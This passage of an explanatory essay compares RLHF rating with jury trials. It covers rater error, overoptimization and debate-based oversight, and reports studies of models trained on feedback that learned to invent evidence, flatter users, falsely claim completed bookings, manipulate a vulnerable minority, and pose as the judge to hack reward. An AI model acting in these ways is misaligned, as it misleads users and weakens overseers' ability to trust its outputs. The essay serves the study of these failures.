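| 11 | 92% | 83% |
| 25 | 98% | 88% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | just under 90% |

The last column never rises above 90%, however many raters vote. Adding raters can also lower accuracy on items that fool most raters but not all. If only 40% of raters get an item right, a majority of 11 gets it right about 25% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask one person about that item.

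Agreement between raters does not show whether they are making the same mistakes. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of items. If both misjudge the same 10% of items and are still right 70% of the time on the rest, they agree on 62%, but each is right only 63% of the time overall. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the correlation between different people's verdicts on the same programs was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Some of that agreement presumably came from seeing real bugs, and some from trying the same easy tests.

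Raters who consult the same chatbot can also share its errors. If 11 raters all ask one model about an item and adopt its answer, their majority is exactly as accurate as that model. If they are also rating that model, their ratings are close to the model's ratings of its own output. It is hard to find out how common this is, since raters who use a chatbot against the rules have a reason to hide it. In their second experiment, which involved online research, Recchia and colleagues forbade participants to use generative AI and made them record their screens. Few developers could do the same with thousands of contractors.

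Jurors aren't independent voters either. All 12 hear the same witnesses, so if nobody mentions the decisive study, none of them will consider it. Condorcet's theorem therefore explains less of a jury's accuracy than its size might lead us to expect, and much more depends on the evidence the two sides present. Raters who all read the same persuasive answer have a similar problem, but they have no second side to supply what is missing.

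### What averaging leaves behind

Many ratings are scores rather than votes, and a similar limit applies to them. Suppose an output has a true quality q, and each rater gives it the score

score = q + b + e.

The bias b is the error that raters have in common. The noise e is the part that varies from rater to rater, for example because one is tired or unusually strict. It averages zero and has variance σ², a measure of how widely the individual errors spread. If the developer averages n independent scores, the average misses the true quality by b plus the mean of the n noise terms. Squaring that error and taking its expected value gives

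mean squared error = b² + σ²/n.

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages zero. More ratings shrink the second term towards zero and leave the first as it was.

On a ten-point scale with bias b = 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 2, one rating has a mean squared error of 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. Averaging sixteen ratings reduces it to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.29. After that, the developer pays for ratings that barely reduce the error, because nearly all of what remains is bias.

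Rater bias damages training when it favours some outputs over others, as when raters prefer confident answers. A bias that was the same for every output would be harmless, because the reward model only has to reproduce differences between outputs. If raters gave every answer half a point too much, for example, their ranking would not change.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to their choices scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The standard error of that figure is about 0.20 with 100 such comparisons, so the developer could still mistake the preference for chance, but it falls to about 0.02 with 10,000. The extra data make the estimate of the raters' mistaken preference more precise, and the model trained on these scores can then learn to exploit that preference.

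Ordinary carelessness does much less harm. Suppose attentive raters pick the better of two outputs 80% of the time, but a fifth of all choices are random clicks. The better output then wins 74% of comparisons, and its lead in the reward model falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The order is still right, and the reward model learns it with enough data. A developer can also manage with one rating per output, because the reward model learns patterns across thousands of outputs and careful ratings of similar outputs offset a careless one.

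Wen and colleagues found a bias in human raters that a reward model would inherit. In a pilot study, people judged programs mostly by running simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. Wen and colleagues then simulated a rater who approved any program that passed the two simplest tests. The simulated verdicts correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than the programs' correctness did (0.49). A reward model that learned to predict these raters perfectly would learn to reward programs that pass easy tests.

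### More time and more discussion

If the shared errors come from haste, slower ratings should reduce b itself. Several experiments bear on this, though none varied only the time.

The strongest evidence comes from reading comprehension. Wen and colleagues gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right. The readers could see the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and a model's argument for one of the answers. They used the full three minutes, and before the model had any RLHF, they were right 57–59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people with enough time can evidently agree on questions that hurried readers get wrong nearly half the time. But these groups didn't see a model's argument, which may account for some of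 the difference. Programming students who had ten minutes and could run the code were right 69% of the time. The patent examiners who granted more applications after losing time are further evidence that time affects judgments.

In their second, less encouraging experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to check GPT-4's answers on law, surgery and Lojban, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The research roughly doubled the odds that participants gave to the right answer. But GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so people would also have improved on average just by growing more confident in it. Participants ended up being right 73–74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every answer. In a later wave, they could take longer than 20 minutes and earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers, but few took the extra time.

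Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much. Still, the result is a reason to have raters research a question before they see the model's answer, since extra time may help them more if they haven't yet been told what to look for.

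Discussion can spread one juror's insight to the rest, which neither voting nor solitary study can do. Suppose each juror has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw in a toxicologist's argument, and anyone can recognise it once another juror points it out. If 12 jurors voted without talking, most would usually miss the flaw. If they talk first, the chance that at least one of them raises it is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. Shared errors of this kind are common in votes, and discussion can correct them because the group can do as well as its most observant member.

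The calculation assumes that jurors accept a good point whoever makes it, and that they don't accept bad points as readily. But a forceful juror with a mistaken theory could persuade the others, and the 12 votes would then carry little more information than his alone. It is hard to tell which effect is larger in real juries, because courts rarely learn the true answer.

A developer could borrow the useful part of jury deliberation without putting raters in a room. Each rater would write down any specific fault she found, and the others would check it before the final vote. This would work best for programs, where one input that makes the code fail proves the fault. It would work less well for a research plan, where raters may disagree about whether an objection is a fault.

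### The cost of a mistake

Spending days on a trial and minutes on a rating seems justified, because one wrong verdict can send an innocent person to prison, while one wrong rating among 100,000 has no noticeable effect on the reward model.

The comparison with a trial changes when we count all the ratings together. Suppose an error shared across the ratings makes a model answer one more medical question per thousand incorrectly. If the model answers ten million medical questions a day, it gives 10,000 more wrong answers daily. A reward model applies the same mistake to every output it scores, whereas separate juries mostly make separate mistakes. The stakes of the ratings as a whole are therefore closer to those of a law, which applies to many cases, than to those of a single verdict. How quickly each rating is made is a poor guide to how much care the whole set deserves.

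How strict a court or a rater should be depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let A be the cost of approving a wrong output, R the cost of rejecting a correct one, and p the probability that the output is correct. Approving has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) · A is less than p · R, which means when

p > A / (A + R).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which matches the civil standard. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Courts do not attach a number to reasonable doubt, but they clearly want a threshold well above one half.

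A developer's pay scheme for raters can support or undermine such a standard. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. A verdict at 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong could expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, which makes sense in an experiment that needs decisions. In training, the same scheme would encourage raters to hide their doubts, the opposite of what a reasonable-doubt standard requires.

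A scheme closer to the criminal standard might pay a rater $10 for withholding approval, $11 for approving a correct output and nothing for approving a wrong one. She would then expect to earn more by approving only if she were more than about 91% sure the output was correct. But she could reject everything unread and earn $10 each time, so the developer would need to mix in outputs it knows to be correct and check whether she approves them.

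Another way to be strict is to require more votes. In the United States, a jury must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. The next table shows what happens when 11 raters vote separately, each approving 70% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. In the last column, 10% of items again fool all 11 raters, who approve the wrong outputs among them and reject the correct ones.

| Votes needed for approval | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio with shared error |
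|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 | 92% | 7.8% | 12 | 4.9 |
| 8 of 11 | 57% | 0.4% | 133 | 4.9 |
| 9 of 11 | 31% | 0.06% | 541 | 2.8 |

A stricter voting rule makes approval far more informative when raters make mistakes independently, though it also rejects many correct outputs. When raters share the same errors, it rejects just as many correct outputs for no benefit, because the wrong outputs that remain are the ones all the raters like. A stricter rule is therefore worthwhile only after the developer has dealt with the errors raters share.

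### Measuring raters and reviewing hard items slowly

Volume also lets developers measure how accurate their raters are, which courts can't do with jurors. A juror hears one case, and usually nobody can check the verdict against the truth. A developer can include outputs with known answers among the hundreds a rater judges each week, without telling her which they are. If she approves 120 out of 400 outputs that the developer knows to be wrong, her false-approval rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The developer can then retrain her, give her votes less weight or assign her to subjects she knows better.

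Developers can also reserve the slow procedure for the outputs that need it. Suppose three raters spend three minutes each on an output and are each right 90% of the time. If they disagree, an expert spends an hour on it and is right 95% of the time. If the raters' mistakes are independent, all three agree on 73% of outputs and are almost never wrong when they do. Accuracy over all outputs is nearly 99%, and the average output takes 25 minutes of human time, compared with 60 if the expert reviewed everything.

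Courts also use their slowest procedure sparingly. Only about 2% of felony cases and fewer than 1% of civil cases in state courts end in a jury trial, according to Hannaford-Agor and Moffett. The parties largely decide which cases go to trial by refusing to settle or plead guilty, so a case goes to trial because of disagreement, much as an output goes to the expert.

Disagreement between raters doesn't reveal shared errors, because the raters agree on outputs that fool all of them. If 10% of items fool all three raters, the expert never sees those items, and overall accuracy falls to about 89%. The developer can detect this problem by also sending the expert a random sample of the items on which the raters agreed. In this example, the raters are wrong on about 13% of those items, so a sample of 200 would contain about 27 mistakes, enough to alert the developer to a systematic problem.

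This works only if the expert can see what the raters missed. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs themselves can be misled in the same way as their raters. They define true reward as the judgment of experts without a time limit, preferably several of them, and consider it too expensive to collect on a large scale. A slow review is most useful when it adds a different method as well as more time. For each programming problem in their study, people working without time pressure had written an average of 34 tests. These exposed bugs that two or three simple tests missed, but nobody has a comparable set of tests for a research plan.

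## Persuaders that learn from verdicts

RLHF shifts a model's outputs towards whatever raters approve. If raters share an error that leads them to approve a fault, that fault can be rare at the start of training and common by the end. Lawyers also adapt to the people who decide their cases, but they do so slowly, and they usually face another lawyer who is adapting too.

### How a rater's error becomes a model's habit

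Suppose a model answers medical questions, and 2% of its answers cite a clinical guideline that doesn't exist. The raters don't look guidelines up, and an answer that cites one looks better researched. The model can produce these false citations without any plan to fool the raters, because language models choose their words partly at random.

At each update, the reward model scores the answers that cite a guideline slightly higher than the others, and their wording becomes a little more likely, so the next batch contains a few more invented guidelines.

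The odds of an invented guideline grow like compound interest. If each update multiplies them by 1.1, the share of answers containing an invented guideline rises from 2% to about 70% after 50 updates and to over 99% after 100. Unlike a lawyer inventing a precedent, who knows it is false, the model can develop this habit whether or not it represents the guideline as false.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that a model may avoid learning some of its raters' errors, because "reward the right answer" is a simpler pattern to learn than a long list of exceptions. They cite a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its mistakes. A model is most likely to learn errors that follow a simple rule, such as approving whatever agrees with the rater.

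Harris and colleagues tested a remedy for that last error. A model judged whether a user's one-digit addition was correct, and the reward favoured agreeing with the user. During training, each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without these descriptions. But three of nine training runs failed to improve, and the method requires a developer to know how suggestible the source of each reward is.

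### Picking the best of many drafts

A developer can exploit a reward model's errors without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n drafts and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Researchers often use this method to study the same problem because its mathematics is simpler than that of training.

The usual measure of how far the chosen drafts have moved from the model's ordinary output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. For best-of-n it is

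D = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. To see why, give each possible draft a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's drafts that score lower. An ordinary draft is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n drafts has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so that expression is also how much more likely selection makes a draft of that rank. D is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected drafts, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, and the formula follows. It is exact when no two drafts tie.

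Suppose that 30% of a model's drafts are right, 68% are plainly wrong, and 2% are wrong in a way that every rater finds more convincing than the truth. A reward model trained on those raters' judgments scores the right drafts at about 8, the plainly wrong ones at about 3, and the convincing wrong ones at about 10, with tiny differences that break ties.

| Drafts (n) | Distance from the original (D) | Average score of the chosen draft | Chosen draft is right | Chosen draft is convincing but wrong |
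|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.6 | 30% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 7.1 | 71% | 8% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 8.1 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 9.5 | 27% | 73% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 10.0 | 1% | 99% |

Selection helps a great deal with eight drafts, because there is usually a right one and no convincing wrong one. With 256 drafts, there is almost always a convincing wrong one, and the reward model picks it. The score keeps rising as drafts are added, so a developer who saw only the third column would keep adding more.

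Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a curve of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed the true score of far more outputs than people could rate, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models (the proxies) on its judgments, then optimized a language model against them. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

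They fitted simple formulas to the curves. The gain in true score was close to d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of D. α reflects how much the early optimization helps, and β reflects how quickly the optimization starts to exploit the proxy's errors. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping earlier.

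These models are old and the "true" score also came from a model, so the constants are weak evidence about current systems. The general problem remains, because a developer can stop at the peak only by measuring the true score, which requires ground truth.

### What lawyers learn from juries

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", such as an injured worker who goes to court once, from "repeat players", such as an insurance company that litigates similar claims every week. Repeat players gain expertise and can accept a loss in one case to do better over the whole series. They can also settle cases likely to produce an unfavourable ruling and fight those likely to produce a useful one, which gradually shifts the law in their favour. A model in training is an extreme repeat player, because training improves its average reward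 regardless of how any single answer is rated.

A party with enough money can also rehearse with a mock trial. A jury consultant recruits people from the area where the case will be heard, lawyers present a short version of each side, and the consultant watches the recruits deliberate. The lawyers then drop the arguments that did not persuade the recruits. Social scientists helped popularise this kind of research in the early 1970s, when they surveyed local residents for the defence of the Harrisburg Seven, a group of antiwar activists. In effect, this is best-of-n with a small n. A lawyer who tests five opening statements and keeps the best has moved a distance of 0.81 from what she would ordinarily say.

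Few lawyers see many verdicts. State courts in the United States held roughly 125,000 jury trials in 2019. Counting one lead lawyer on each side, that gave lawyers about 250,000 chances to learn from a jury. The country has about 1.3 million lawyers, so at that rate each would get one chance about every five years. A specialist who tried five cases a year for thirty years would see 150 verdicts.

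Even a small training experiment supplies far more verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to argue about short stories with another model as judge. The debater wrote two alternative speeches at each of its two turns, so each debate had four endings, and the judge gave a verdict on each. Two such debates on each of 1,252 questions gave 10,016 verdicts. The researchers collected two batches of that size, or about 20,000 verdicts, over 130 times as many as the specialist sees in a career. A run with 1,000 updates and 1,000 scored outputs per update would produce a million.

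A lawyer also learns less from each verdict than a model learns from each score. When she loses, the cause may be her closing speech, the facts, the other lawyer or an unusual jury, and she can't try the case again to find out. A model can answer one question many times and have the same reward model score each answer, so any difference in score comes from the answers. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to predict whether they would reach their own minimum goal in a coming case. The lawyers were overconfident, and those with more years of experience predicted no better. Predicting a result is a different skill from persuading a jury, but the finding suggests that lawyers learn little from outcomes.

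Lawyers close some of this gap by sharing methods. *Reptile*, a 2009 manual by David Ball and Don Keenan, taught plaintiffs' lawyers to present a defendant's conduct as a danger to the whole community, jurors included. Defence lawyers read it and began preparing their witnesses for the technique and asking judges to forbid it. When a method works on juries, the other side has a reason to expose it, but ordinary RLHF has no opposing party to do this.

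Every trial brings new jurors, so a trick that works on one unusual person is of little use in later trials. But a reward model often stays fixed while the persuader trains against it, so the persuader can exploit the same quirk thousands of times. Developers can collect fresh ratings of the changed outputs and retrain the reward model, which should remove the tricks that people notice but won't remove errors that the raters share.

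### A prosecutor trained on Old Bailey trials

In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues at Microsoft and Princeton published *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, which puts a persuader of this kind in a simulated courtroom. The study used 1,221 cases from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small language model acted as the prosecutor and a larger one, Qwen3.5-35B, as a juror.

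The prosecutor spoke three times, and after each speech the juror replied and gave a probability that it would convict. A "neutral" juror started at 0.5 and a "stubborn" one at 0.1. The prosecutor's reward was

reward = final probability − starting probability + 0.1 × format score,

where the format score rewarded it for laying out its reasoning and claims correctly. Nothing in the formula rewarded honesty. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 of the cases for 100 steps, and kept the other 100 cases for testing.

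The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's probability of conviction by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. The larger prosecutor raised it by 0.37 before training and 0.86 after. The trained prosecutors therefore left the juror at 0.96 on average, so it must have ended above 0.5 in at least 92% of cases, whether the evidence was strong or weak. Wei and colleagues measured persuasion, not accuracy, but verdicts from a juror that nearly always favours conviction are weak evidence of who is guilty.

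The prosecutors also became less honest. Qwen3.5-35B, now used as an auditor, searched the transcripts for 42 kinds of persuasion. Wei and colleagues class 11 of these as misaligned, including threats, misrepresentation and impersonating an authority. The number of different misaligned strategies per case rose by more than a quarter. Invented evidence increased most, from about one claim per case before the stubborn juror to more than six. It rose more than fourfold for both prosecutors.

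By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of cases when it had trained against the neutral juror, and in nearly all cases when it had trained against the stubborn one. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a demanding listener forces the prosecutor to run a better investigation, but that prosecutor has to report the results truthfully. If a persuader can make up evidence, a stricter standard may lead it to make up more.

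The prosecutors also invented more on tasks outside the training, when Wei and colleagues had them persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change his diet. To find out why training favoured invention, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts, adjusting for the strength of each case and the prompt used. Misrepresentation, false information and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the strategies most strongly linked to conviction. Logical argument was also linked to conviction, so honest persuasion could work too, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest strategies.

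Wei and colleagues ran a test that bears on whether the prosecutors were lying. They extracted claims that a prosecutor had invented and asked it whether each was an accurate fact about the case. For example, in the case of Francis Smith, who killed a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, a prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The inventions became easier to spot as training went on, yet the more trained a prosecutor was, the more often it accepted a given invention as true. It made this mistake more often when asked mid-argument than when asked separately. Some of the inventions therefore look more like confusion than deceit, though they mislead the juror just as much.

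Wei and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misaligned strategies. Telling the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable reduced their number by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one before training began. Fine-tuning on 614 honest transcripts reduced it further, by up to 45%. Both effects faded as the prosecutors trained for convictions. Sometimes the model listed a strategy as forbidden in its written reasoning and then used it in its speech. Training the prosecutors to recognise inventions made them almost perfect at it but barely changed their behaviour.

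Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every misaligned strategy that the auditor found. After 200 steps, the prosecutors used about 55% fewer of these strategies, and 60 to 72% fewer if they had first been shown honest transcripts by GPT-5.4-mini. They also gained less persuasive power. Without those transcripts, the shift in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts. It also requires an auditor with a full list of the real evidence, which nobody has for a new scientific claim.

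Two features of the experiment limit the comparison with trials. First, the juror was a model, and human jurors might have resisted the pressure or asked where a claim came from. Second, nobody spoke for the defendant. A defence lawyer with the same list of evidence could presumably have pointed out at least the cruder inventions, as the auditor did. The experiment was therefore a one-sided proceeding whose only speaker improved with every verdict, which is close to the position of a model in RLHF.

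### Do human raters fall for a trained model?

Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train one model on reading questions and another on programming problems. Human raters, working under the time limits described earlier, then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences from a public comparison site.

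| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved | Raters' verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming | +14.3 points | up 18.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

The outputs barely became more correct. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after training. If about half of the answers were right, those figures imply that raters approved around 55% of the right answers before training and 48% after it. The likelihood ratio of approval therefore fell from about 1.3 to about 0.7, so approval after training was evidence that the answer was wrong. This calculation is rough because Wen and colleagues measured false approvals only on questions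 that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The trained reading model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the simple tests raters tended to run. Wen and colleagues had not asked for this behavior and present it as a result of ordinary RLHF.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was ordinary. They found that the code cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't score correctness, training could only make the answers sound more convincing.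 When they repeated the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the version that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason in writing before answering. Training now raised the reward and also raised accuracy, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose.

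The critique leaves much untested. Chandna and colleagues did not have people rate the repaired model's answers, so they don't know whether its remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, which produced the largest rise in errors, or separate the effect of the newer model from that of written reasoning. For programming, they checked the code and found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. This casts doubt on the 18-point rise there, but they haven't refuted it because they did not rerun the training.

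Wen and colleagues said that limited information was part of the design, since real raters have limited information too. The published paper didn't mention the truncation. It is hard to defend for the model, which would normally see the whole task in training, but easier to defend for the reward model, because a reward model that can't see the story is in much the same position as a rater who can't follow a proof. The repaired experiment shows that training can go well when the grader has what it needs to check the answer, which raters of superhuman outputs may lack.

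### Approval from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for feedback can teach a model to mislead, and that this has happened in products. They distinguish paid raters' feedback from users' feedback. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise of her own business plan is judging her own case, which courts have long forbidden.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users who wanted advice, emotional support or help with a booking. The models learned to encourage harmful habits and to claim they had made bookings when they had not. Even if only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognise and mislead them while treating everyone else normally. A developer checking a random sample of conversations would probably miss this, because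 98 in 100 would look fine. Having a second model veto bad examples helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

OpenAI met a milder version of the problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed poor decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

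OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good before the release. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The trial measured how much users liked the model, which is close to what the new reward had trained it to improve. The incident doesn't show how much damage users' ratings do on their own, because the update changed several things at once.

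### Training against an opponent

The debate experiments described earlier mostly used models that had never been trained to win debates. If the main danger comes from training on verdicts, having an opponent must also help during training. In early work described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan trained debaters against copies of themselves, but according to Arnesen and colleagues, this did not significantly improve the experimental judge's accuracy.

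Arnesen and colleagues found a small improvement. They trained one version of their model to win debates and another to win consultancies, both about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts to make it less inclined to agree with whoever was speaking. The reward was the judge's confidence in the speaker's side, so neither model's training used ground truth.

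| | Training for debate | Training for consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the experimental judge | Up 4 points | No clear change |
| Words quoted from the story | Up 96% | Down 70% |
| Correlation between success with this judge and with an untrained GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Both the debater and the consultant became more persuasive. The debater did so by quoting more of the story, which also convinced a different judge. The consultant repeated itself and relied more on whatever worked on the judge it had trained with. It also quoted less, though the drop was barely statistically significant.

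The debaters' rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The experimental judge was right 68% of the time after reading one consultant, 77% after reading a debate, and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of the gain therefore came from reading both sides. Single-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, also worked as well as two-turn debates.

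Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a more realistic arrangement, in which the persuader chose its own answer and the experimental judge could see all of it. The paper comes from Google DeepMind and shares several authors with the 2024 study of weak judges. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition mathematics problems, and the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether each solution was correct. In the debate version, another copy of the stronger model wrote a short critique before the verdict. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The solver and critic trained together while the judge stayed fixed.

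Without a critic, the reward and the share of correct solutions followed the curves that Gao and colleagues had described. The solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its outputs contained such comments before a third of the training was over. The experimental judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy under debate stayed near its peak for many more training steps, and the verdicts kept tracking the truth. A developer who trained for too long would therefore lose much less.

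The critic also learned from verdicts. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the experimental judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, though they also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but since it earned nothing for doing so, it learned to find fault with nearly everything.

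They also weakened the experimental judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. The critic then bluffed, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge.

Two results from the same study apply directly to ordinary RLHF. Kenton and colleagues showed the experimental judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, as developers do when they collect comparisons. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster this way than when the judge scored solutions one at a time. They also found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest this is because a grader tends to make the same errors on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more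 specific to the problem. If so, a model could pick up a bad habit from a fairly small number of badly graded examples and apply it widely.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues that used a similar design with a 30-billion-parameter model and easier mathematics problems. Training with a critic made the solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the model had too little left to learn, because it could already solve and judge most of the problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models under the prover-estimator rules described earlier. They report misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

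It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn. Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from fixed critics, which suggests that the critic must keep up with the solver, as defence lawyers did after *Reptile*. But they also cite a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, which imitated training by choosing the best of many drafts. Critiques improved accuracy in that study, and optimizing the critic as well added little.

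Even a critic that knows the truth may struggle to convince a judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train critics. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the experimental judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

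## Appeals and the discovery of mistakes

Some wrong outputs will get past a rater even with a good critic, so it matters whether anyone finds them later. Courts allow decisions to be challenged on appeal, but appeals mainly catch one kind of mistake.

### What an appeal can correct

Suppose the solvent manufacturer loses at trial and appeals. The appeal judges read the trial record and both sides' legal arguments, but they hear no witnesses. The manufacturer can argue that the trial judge should have excluded the worker's toxicologist, or that the judge explained the law wrongly to the jury. If the appeal judges agree and think the mistake could have changed the result, they will often order a new trial.

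On questions of fact, American appeal courts generally ask only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict on the evidence it heard, so the higher court won't decide which toxicologist was right. If the jury believed the wrong expert and nobody broke a rule, the verdict will probably stand. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* describes American criminal appeals as generally limited to procedural errors. They rarely exonerate anyone, and exonerations typically come after appeals end, for example when compelling new evidence emerges.

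In *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?* (2009), the law professors Eisenberg and Heise examined 8,038 civil trials in 46 large American counties and 549 completed appeals. Higher courts reversed 34% of the jury verdicts they reviewed and 28% of the decisions by a trial judge alone. Defendants won a reversal in 41.5% of their appeals, and plaintiffs in 21.5% of theirs. Because few losers appealed, reversals affected only about 2% of the trials.

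A reversal rate doesn't show how many verdicts were factually wrong, or whether appeals find the wrong ones. Brandon Garrett's *Judging Innocence* (2008) comes closer to answering the second question by examining the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. Outside death penalty cases, appeal courts had reversed roughly one in ten of their convictions, about the same share as in a matched group of cases. This suggests that appeals were hardly better than chance at picking out innocent people. However, the sample leaves out any innocent people whom an appeal had already freed for good, since they didn't need a DNA test.

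Unlike AI rating, a trial has a loser with a reason to complain. A manufacturer that loses a lawsuit, for example, knows the case in detail and has to pay if the verdict stands. In American criminal cases, this check applies only to convictions, because prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal.

### Who complains about a wrong approval

When a rater approves a wrong output, the rater is satisfied and the model gets its reward. The user who later receives a similar output may never learn that it is wrong. Developers have several substitutes for an appeal, and each depends on a different person to start it.

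| Procedure | Who starts it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The losing party | Factual mistakes in a trial that followed the rules |
| Expert re-rating | The developer | Errors that the experts share with the raters |
| Audit | The developer or an outsider | Faults in the items that the auditor does not examine |
| User report | A user who notices a problem | Errors that users like or cannot detect |

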